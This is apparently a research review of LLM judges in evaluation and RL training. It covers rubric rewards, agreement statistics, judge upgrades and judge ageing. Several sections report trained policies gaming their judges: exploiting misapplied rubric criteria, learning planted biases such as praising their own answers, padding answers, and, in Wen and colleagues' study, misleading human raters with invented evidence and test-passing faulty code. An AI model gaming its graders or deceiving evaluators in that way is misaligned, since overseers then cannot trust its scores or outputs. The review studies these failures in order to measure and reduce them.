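Researchers validate a judge by showing that it agrees with people on the systems available at the time. Developers then use its judgments in new systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data. As a result, the judge grades systems that partly imitate it, which the original validation didn't cover. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-search method, which would give BM25 a perfect score even though it isn't a perfect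 search engine.

Dietz argues that adding other judges does not break this loop, because researchers can also put into a system anything they can put into an evaluation. They can train a system against a panel of judges, and judges from different model families still share training data. The exception is human judgement, which cannot become a reusable component, so every round of evaluation needs new human assessments of the current systems.

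Zhou's experiment with the panel as training judge fits this argument. GPT-4.1 gave the refusing policy high scores even though it wasn't used to train that policy, which suggests that the problem can arise before a judge is used in training.

Even if developers could train against a judge, its verdict can still be informative for a single comparison if nobody used it to train or select either arm. Dietz's argument applies more strongly to a public benchmark whose judge the whole field has targeted for years.

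An automatic safeguard can keep working after it becomes part of training. Zhou's judge that solved the problems itself still rejected wrong answers when it supplied the reward. Whether a check keeps working depends on whether it has errors that a policy can exploit. Answer keys can have such errors too. In one dataset that Yue and Vance used, the key rejected 37% to 39% of the correct answers, and a Llama policy trained on it learned to answer "I don't know" to 70% of new questions.

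Human judgement is not entirely independent evidence either. Reward models imitate human choices, so a policy trained against one may learn what persuades people as well as what helps them. Zhou cites Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. Fresh raters may share the weaknesses of the people whose choices trained the reward model. But they do not share all the weaknesses of an LLM judge. Few people, for example, would have preferred the Llama policy's refusals to a finished story.

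## Rubrics and what counts as a useful answer

A judge can give a bad answer a high score because it misapplies a criterion. It can also do so while applying every criterion correctly, if the criteria leave out something the reader needs. An independent second judge helps with misapplied criteria, but not with missing ones if both judges use the same list. The two problems are easiest to tell apart when researchers write the criteria down, as in a rubric.

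### How rubric rewards work

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward for RL. Researchers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Anyone can read a rubric to see what earns points, whereas a reward model gives only a single number.

The formula in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is

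R = [Σ w·g (over positive weights) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Negative weights are for things an answer should not contain, so an answer earns those points by avoiding them. The reward is always between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a parent asks how to treat a toddler's fever at home, and the rubric has three criteria:

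| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the dose of paracetamol depends on the child's weight | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Lists at least three signs that the child needs a doctor | +3 | No, only two | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 | No | 2 |

The answer earns 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. If the judge mistakenly credits it with three signs when it lists only two, the reward rises to 1.0. An answer that does list three signs but also recommends an ice bath, which can harm a feverish child, would also get 1.0. In that case the judge has marked every line correctly, but the rubric doesn't penalize the harmful advice.

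### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed an experiment to separate these faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore came from how the judges applied the criteria.

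On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. In most of its errors, GPT-4o-mini marked a criterion as met when the panel did not.

To track what the policy was learning, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and identified the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate in medicine rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with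 7 billion.

The exploitation rate can rise even if a policy is not getting better at fooling its judge. When real improvement slows, fewer of the new credits are deserved, so the share of mistaken ones rises even if their number stays the same. The panel's own scores are easier to interpret. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Training stopped helping about halfway through, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising.

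The researchers had a language model sort 53,447 of the mistaken credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the training judge accepted an answer that covered only some. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the specific one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same.

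Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies without the panel, using 1,000 HealthBench prompts, rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these scores it lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports 25%. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Training against the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, therefore produced a worse model, but one that still scored well above the untrained model. A paper that relied on GPT-4o-mini's scores would have been correct to report an improvement on this benchmark, but would have gotten its size wrong.

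The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrank as the panel's scores rose, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. When the untrained model could read the rubric, the panel gave it 0.75 on medical prompts, about twice the highest score the GPT-4o-mini run reached without the rubric. Much of what the policy had to learn was therefore probably what graders expect an answer to include.

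### When the rubric leaves something out

The paper's most important result concerns the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which had looked like the experiment's success. The three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

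Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and each of the three judge models preferred the untrained model overall. The same pattern appeared in all four runs. The stronger training judge roughly halved the drop in overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science, but even in science the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

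Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is understandable, because listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains something" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

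This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Every run used rubrics with the same kind of imbalance, so we can't tell what a balanced rubric would have done. Length, the number of factual claims and the number of criteria met all rose together, and a training judge that gives longer answers higher scores could have produced some of the same pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. As a next step, they propose putting more weight on errors and training again, which would test the explanation.

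HealthBench does not provide this test. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, but the policy had not trained on them, and the judges who gave the overall ratings did not use them. The rubrics therefore cannot explain why the overall rating fell less on HealthBench, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The reversal may have been milder there because the policy's answers grew less, from about 2,100 characters to 3,400.

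### Which verdict is about usefulness

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. This kind of rubric score has good construct validity as a measure of how much of the expected content an answer covers. It is harder to defend as a measure of usefulness, because an answer can cover all of that content and still be too long or too unreliable to use.

Even without the rubric, the judges had a short, general one in their instructions, so that verdict is not a neutral standard either. The instructions listed the five qualities in the table above and told the judges to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one. That is sensible for medical advice, but it is also a fairly close description of how the trained policy fails.

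Their scale for factual correctness also counts errors. An answer with no errors gets 7, an answer with one or two gets 5, and an answer with five or more gets 1. An answer that makes three times as many claims will therefore tend to get a lower grade, even if the same share of its claims are wrong. Something like this seems to have happened, because the policy's answers included more wrong claims as it met more of the "contains something" criteria, but the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria it met.

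Whether such an answer is worse depends on who reads it. A doctor using it as a checklist can strike out the wrong items and may find the extra correct ones useful, but a worried parent can't tell which items are wrong and might act on any of them. The verdict without the rubric probably better reflects what most patients need, but that is an assumption, and testing it would require giving people the answers and seeing what they decide to do.

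More model judgments cannot settle the question, because the same three models gave both verdicts and a change in their instructions was enough to change the winner. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts, and each panel member scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement. But the experts marked single criteria in answers written by GPT-4, so this supports the panel's marks on a rubric more than its overall preferences. GPT-OSS-120B did as well on this test as the panel members, so it is hard to call the panel a more accurate grader.

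Researchers who report a higher rubric score can therefore claim that the new model covers more of what the rubric lists. To claim that the model is more useful, they also need evidence that the rubric includes what matters to the intended users, and that training has not made the answers worse in ways the rubric does not measure.

### Whether overall verdicts follow from the criteria

With a rubric reward, the total follows from the marks by arithmetic. Many benchmarks instead give the judge a list of criteria and ask for one overall verdict, and nothing forces that verdict to reflect the criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether it does on Arena-Hard. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted the formula

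overall = β₀ + β₁·correctness + β₂·completeness + β₃·safety + β₄·conciseness + β₅·style + error

where each β is the weight that the judge implicitly gives to a criterion. They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much of the variation in overall verdicts was left unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
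| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 90% |

All five of DeepSeek's scores for a pair of answers would help very little in predicting which answer it preferred overall. If a paper used this judge and described its win rate as a measure of correctness, safety and the other criteria, that description would reflect the judge's prompt more than its verdicts.

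The criteria were also hard to tell apart. Discriminant validity means that scores for different qualities differ, but the correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. As in *Style Outweighs Substance*, the judges gave all their scores at once, which may have inflated the correlations. When they scored one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models did not, so joint scoring is probably not the whole explanation. Better models may also be better at most things, in which case high correlations are not a fault in the judge.

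Unexplained variation is not always a fault either. Some of it may come from limiting scores to a five-point scale, and a judge might correctly notice a problem that none of the five criteria covers. The study also tested only one benchmark, with judges that are now old. Still, it shows how a leaderboard can hide inconsistency. Many individual verdicts did not follow from the judges' own scores, but after the researchers converted the verdicts into Arena-Hard's usual rankings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation.

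### Reproducing and reducing rubric exploitation

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to work out which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

reward = J + 0.5·b

where J is an ordinary judge's rubric score and b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if not. The four features were particular words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers tried each one on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total reward kept rising while J levelled off or fell.

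The policy began to exploit the bias between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. It did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the answers. Biases towards features like detail or clear layout are therefore worrying, because those features often accompany quality.

Wang and colleagues also tested the finished policies on other benchmarks. Among the policies trained on instruction following, the one without a planted bias scored 33.3 on a separate instruction-following test, and the one that learned to praise its own answers scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. That gap may be noise, but a researcher who used only Arena-Hard would have missed the drop in instruction following.

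The planted bonus was large, because the researchers counted any answer with a J above 0.5 as having completed the task. So the experiment is better evidence of what happens once a policy finds a strong bias than of how often policies find one in ordinary training.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make such tricks less profitable. At each training step they removed a random share of the criteria from the reward, usually 30% or 50%. All the answers to a prompt faced the same shortened rubric, so the comparison between them stayed fair. On average this only scales down an answer's advantage over the others in its group, but it also adds noise with variance

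f(1 − f) · Σ w²δ²

Here f is the share of criteria dropped, w is a criterion's weight, and δ is how far the answer's mark on that criterion lies above or below the group's average. Suppose f is 0.5 and an answer is ahead by 6 points. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the variance is 0.25 × 36 = 9. If it comes from six criteria worth 1 point each, the variance is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. An answer whose lead is spread over many criteria therefore gets a steadier reward than one with the same lead from a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

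They trained Qwen3-8B against GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policies on prompts from other benchmarks:

| Field and share dropped | Best score from Claude | Average score, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
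| Science, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, all three runs peaked near step 200, and a team that stopped there without dropout would have had a policy about 10 points better than that of a team that used dropout and kept training. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, so the team could not have used them to decide when to stop. How researchers choose the criteria also matters. In medicine, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most averaged 27.0, which was worse than making no change.

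Each condition had only one run, and late in the science run without dropout every answer reached the length limit, so cut-off answers may account for some of the fall. Claude also graded with rubrics, so its scores could not reveal a problem that those rubrics did not mention, and removing criteria at random cannot add a missing one. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses that problem more directly, with a method that repairs rubrics before training starts.

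### People can accept wrong answers too

People can't always settle what counts as a useful answer when judges disagree, because training can mislead people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human approval. The first model's rewards came from reward models trained on people's judgments. The second was rewarded for passing two simple tests, because the people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests too.

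Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a story was correct, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval, in points | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after |
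|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments on the same kind of task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests the students wrote. People's false-positive rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, which would be more than enough for the worse method to win in the hypothetical example at the start.

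Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story model received only the opening of each story during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. A policy trained this way had little chance to learn to answer correctly, although it could learn to sound correct.

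The critics repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer set-up but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text.

The original researchers defend their design in a reply included with the LessWrong version of the critique, pointing out that cutting long inputs is common in RL software and that people in a hurry cannot check a long source either. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that imitates hurried people, but a weaker one of hiding most of the story from the policy, since a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that.

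The critique does not overturn Wen and colleagues' measurements of human raters. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. Wen and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that human raters can confirm an improvement that isn't real, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training causes this.

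More time might have helped those raters, because each question had a correct answer they could have found. Experts can also disagree about what a good answer is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of only 0.087 among experts rating how AI answers handled boundaries. Roughly, less than a tenth of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters and from noise. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. A judge can learn to predict the average of such ratings, but that average may not match any expert's view of a good answer.

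## What agreement with human raters does and does not show

Papers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people, even though human ratings are imperfect. They measure this agreement in several ways, and each supports a different premise in the argument that a higher win rate means a more useful model.

| Statistic | What it measures | What it helps to support |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict | The judge prefers what people prefer |
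| Cohen's kappa | Percent agreement, adjusted for matches expected by chance | The judge prefers what people prefer |
| Rank correlation with a leaderboard | How closely the judge's order of models matches the order from human votes | The judge errs alike on those models |
| Test-retest consistency | How often the judge repeats its own verdict on the same item | The difference is not noise from the judge |

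Percent agreement and kappa can't show that people prefer the more useful answer. Test-retest consistency measures only the judge's own randomness, so the result could still change with another set of prompts or another training run. None of these measures helps show that the new method caused the difference.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose a judge and a person each accept 80% of answers and agree on 85% of them. If they had accepted answers at random at those rates, they would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieves:

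κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a human rater agree on 85% of answers and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with this rater 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

The trivia study by Thakur and colleagues shows why correcting for chance matters. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but still gave models scores more than 10 points away from the human scores. Scott's pi, another chance-corrected measure, was a better indicator of how close the scores would be. Judges with a pi above 80, where 100 is perfect agreement, gave scores within about 5 points of the human ones.

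The main objection to kappa is that it depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If half the answers are good, kappa is 0.80. If 95% are good, the judge still agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.43. The judge's error rates, which determine whether a comparison between two arms is fair, are the same in both cases. A low kappa on very uneven data is therefore weak evidence against a judge, and reporting the two error rates is more informative.

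Kappa is uninformative when every correct label is the same. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a standard way of loading one benchmark that always puts the better answer in position A. A judge that picks A 90% of the time then has an observed agreement of 90% and a chance agreement of 90%, so its kappa is 0. Every other judge that makes any mistakes also has a kappa of 0. With the positions randomised, the same benchmark gave kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

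### An audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 human comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, 350 items from JudgeBench on which one answer is objectively better, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

| Benchmark | Kappa, worst to best judge | Average gap between percent agreement and kappa |
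|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, and each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its percent agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance, but chance seems to explain only about a fifth of it. They put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible labels (A, B and tie). Agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. The rest of the gap probably arises because their percent agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them.

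If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on MT-Bench when they counted ties. Human voters in that study agreed with each other 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45. So a judge with a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The kappa is low largely because people often disagree about which chatbot answer is better.

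A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge picks the correct answer. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. So a judge's agreement with people's preferences is weak evidence for a paper that uses the judge to claim its method makes answers more accurate.

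Consistency was an even poorer guide to a judge's quality. A judge that always chose the answer on the left would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1, but swapping the order of the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts there and 37% on JudgeBench.

The audit also found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the judges' verdicts (below 0.011 for every judge), yet three of five judges preferred padded answers in the padding tests. The correlation can be near zero despite a real preference if longer answers win on some prompts and lose on others, so the padding tests are better evidence about padding. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from one set of instructions.

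They recommend a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar statistic next to percent agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report how far the judge favours one position.
3. Repeat the judging at least three times, with randomness turned down and stored results switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
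5. If test-retest consistency is above 0.95, check that the judge picks the answer in position A between 40% and 60% of the time before calling it reliable.

These checks are easy to run and would catch some bad judges. But none of them compares the judge's errors on the baseline with its errors on the new method, so a judge could pass all five and still pick the worse method.

### How good agreement can hide a wrong comparison

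In the invented example near the start of this report, the judge prefers the worse of two methods. It agrees with the reference standard on 86% of the baseline's answers and 74% of the new method's, which averages 80%. Its overall kappa is 0.58, higher than that of any judge in the audit on MT-Bench. A reader who saw only the average agreement and the kappa would have no warning that the result is wrong. Reporting error rates separately for each arm would provide that warning and make it possible to correct the scores.

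A judge's scores can also correlate with a person's because both give higher scores to answers to easy prompts, even if they disagree about which answer to each prompt is better. Suppose a person scores two answers to an easy prompt 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard prompt 3 and 2. A judge gives them 8 and 9, then 2 and 3. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.95, but the judge picked the worse answer both times.

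Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much this matters in practice. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Three answers came from the same Llama model and the fourth from a larger one, so the judge had to compare fairly similar models, as in most training research.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation in both sets of scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), so much of the agreement came from those differences and not from identifying the better answer to a given prompt.

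Landesberg then had the judge pick the best of the four answers. It was right 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. Its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have.

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and scored two answers to the same prompt equally in 67% of comparisons. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the answers side by side reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But full side-by-side comparison isn't a dependable fix, because it did worse than scoring answers one at a time when Landesberg tested it on sets of four.

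When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart. A validation set with many obviously bad answers can therefore make a judge look much better than it will be at comparing two similar methods.

The pattern held for five other judges on 500 of the prompts, but its size varied. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.31 and 0.23, and achieved 19%. These figures are only as reliable as the reference scores, which came with the dataset and which Landesberg treats as a proxy for true quality.

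Weak discrimination within prompts is a serious problem for a training judge, because methods such as GRPO base the reward on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. Landesberg did not train any models, so the study doesn't show how much damage weak discrimination does. Overall agreement is in any case a poor way to choose a training judge, since the reasoning and non-reasoning judges had similar agreement but led to very different policies.

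### Why imperfect judges can still rank models

The same weakness does less harm when researchers compare two arms over many prompts. Both arms answer the same prompts, so a judge that scores every answer to an easy prompt 3 points higher raises both arms' scores on that prompt equally and doesn't change the difference between them. Random mistakes about individual answers also tend to average out over hundreds of prompts, but mistakes that favour one arm don't. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable check for comparing whole systems.

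A judge can rank models well without agreeing closely with people on single answers, so a paper that only needs a ranking should not have to show near-perfect agreement. The best-known evidence for this is the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, in which crude judges ranked nine models almost exactly as people did. One of them, Mistral 7B, ranked the models slightly better than the Llama 3 judges that agreed most closely with people on single answers.

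But a high rank correlation is weaker evidence than it looks when the models are close. The usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take 20 models and divide them into ten pairs of neighbours: 1st and 2nd, 3rd and 4th, and so on. If a judge reverses every pair, each d is 1 and the sum of d² is 20. The correlation is then 1 − 120/7,980, or 0.985.

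Length-adjusted AlpacaEval has a reported correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. A judge can correlate this well with a leaderboard and still get the order wrong for many models ranked next to each other. A model trained with a new method and its baseline are usually that close, since they often differ by only a few points.

### When researchers replace the judge

A judge's measured agreement with human raters does not carry over to its successor. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested what happens when researchers switch to a larger or newer judge, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

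The smallest increase in model size improved accuracy most. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 62% with the 4-billion one. The researchers tested 18 single-step upgrades across three sets of answer pairs. Only this step remained significant on both LLMBar and votes from Chatbot Arena after they corrected for the number of tests, and no other step remained significant on any set. On the third set, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 was no more accurate than the smallest (77% and 78%).

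The other upgrades could still change results. The test compares the number of verdicts the new judge corrects with the number it gets newly wrong. If the judge corrects 50 and gets 50 newly wrong, accuracy stays the same but 100 verdicts change, and those changes could favour one arm.

No judge was best on every dataset. Even the newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. The best judge had clear room for improvement on PandaLM, where its kappa was 0.75 and people's was 0.92, but on a set of technical questions the best judge scored higher than people, with 0.62 against 0.56. Reporting the human kappa next to the judge's makes both easier to interpret.

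Yang and colleagues also found that, in their own experiment with judges that debate each other, their program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict. It kept no record of how often this happened. They therefore recommend reporting how many verdicts the program could read and what it did with the rest. If one arm's answers cause more unreadable verdicts, a rule like this can change that arm's win rate without any judgment of the answers.

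When comparing training methods, it is safest to rescore every model with the same version of the judge. A baseline's published score is not comparable with a new method's score from a newer judge, and even the ranking can change, as it did when the SimPO models were rescored. Using the same model name may not guarantee the same version, because companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it.

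### When the answers change

Answers can also become harder to judge while the judge stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to judge answers to difficult maths problems. They trained the judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, then tested them on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one in both orders. The table shows accuracy on problems outside the training set for judges trained with SFT and DPO combined.

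| Judge | Trained on weaker models, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, under all three training methods in the study. Ageing does not explain all of the drop. Before any fine-tuning, the same three models were also 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on the stronger models' answers, probably because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from retraining is better evidence of ageing, since it compares two judges on the same answers. It ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points across the nine combinations of judge and training method.

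Singh and colleagues also found that most judges did worse on problems they had not seen in training. Mistral 24B, trained on the stronger models' answers, was right on 81% of new pairs about problems from its training but 71% of pairs about new problems. Testing a fine-tuned judge on familiar problems can therefore overstate its accuracy on new ones by about ten points.

These results matter for training research because a new training method also produces answers unlike those used to validate the judge. Agreement with human raters on the baseline's answers supports a comparison only if it also holds for the new method's answers, a property called transport. The study covers only maths and doesn't compare answers from different models, so it can't show which method would benefit when transport fails.

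### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these statistics comes with an obvious pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one by asking whether the judge represents a group of raters as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside.
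2. On each item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining raters, and how well the rater set aside agrees with them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Items where they do equally well count towards both shares.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge, and the authors use 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
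5. Repeat for every rater, correct for the number of tests, and count how many raters the judge beats. It passes if it beats at least half.

The result can depend on the allowance. Suppose that on 100 items the rater does better on 20, the judge does better on 15, and they do equally well on 65. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 80% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge needs to beat a threshold of 65%. It is about 2.5 standard errors above that, so it wins. With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold rises to 75%, and the judge doesn't win because it is less than one standard error above it. A pass therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a typical rater, and papers should state the allowance they used.

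Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With plain instructions, none of the six passed on MT-Bench, a dataset that played a large part in establishing LLM judges. The test sets aside one rater at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as that rater does. GPT-4o did so on 77% of items on average, but it did not significantly beat any of the three experts. This isn't strong evidence against GPT-4o, because most items had only two raters, which left a single person's opinion to compare it with once one was set aside.

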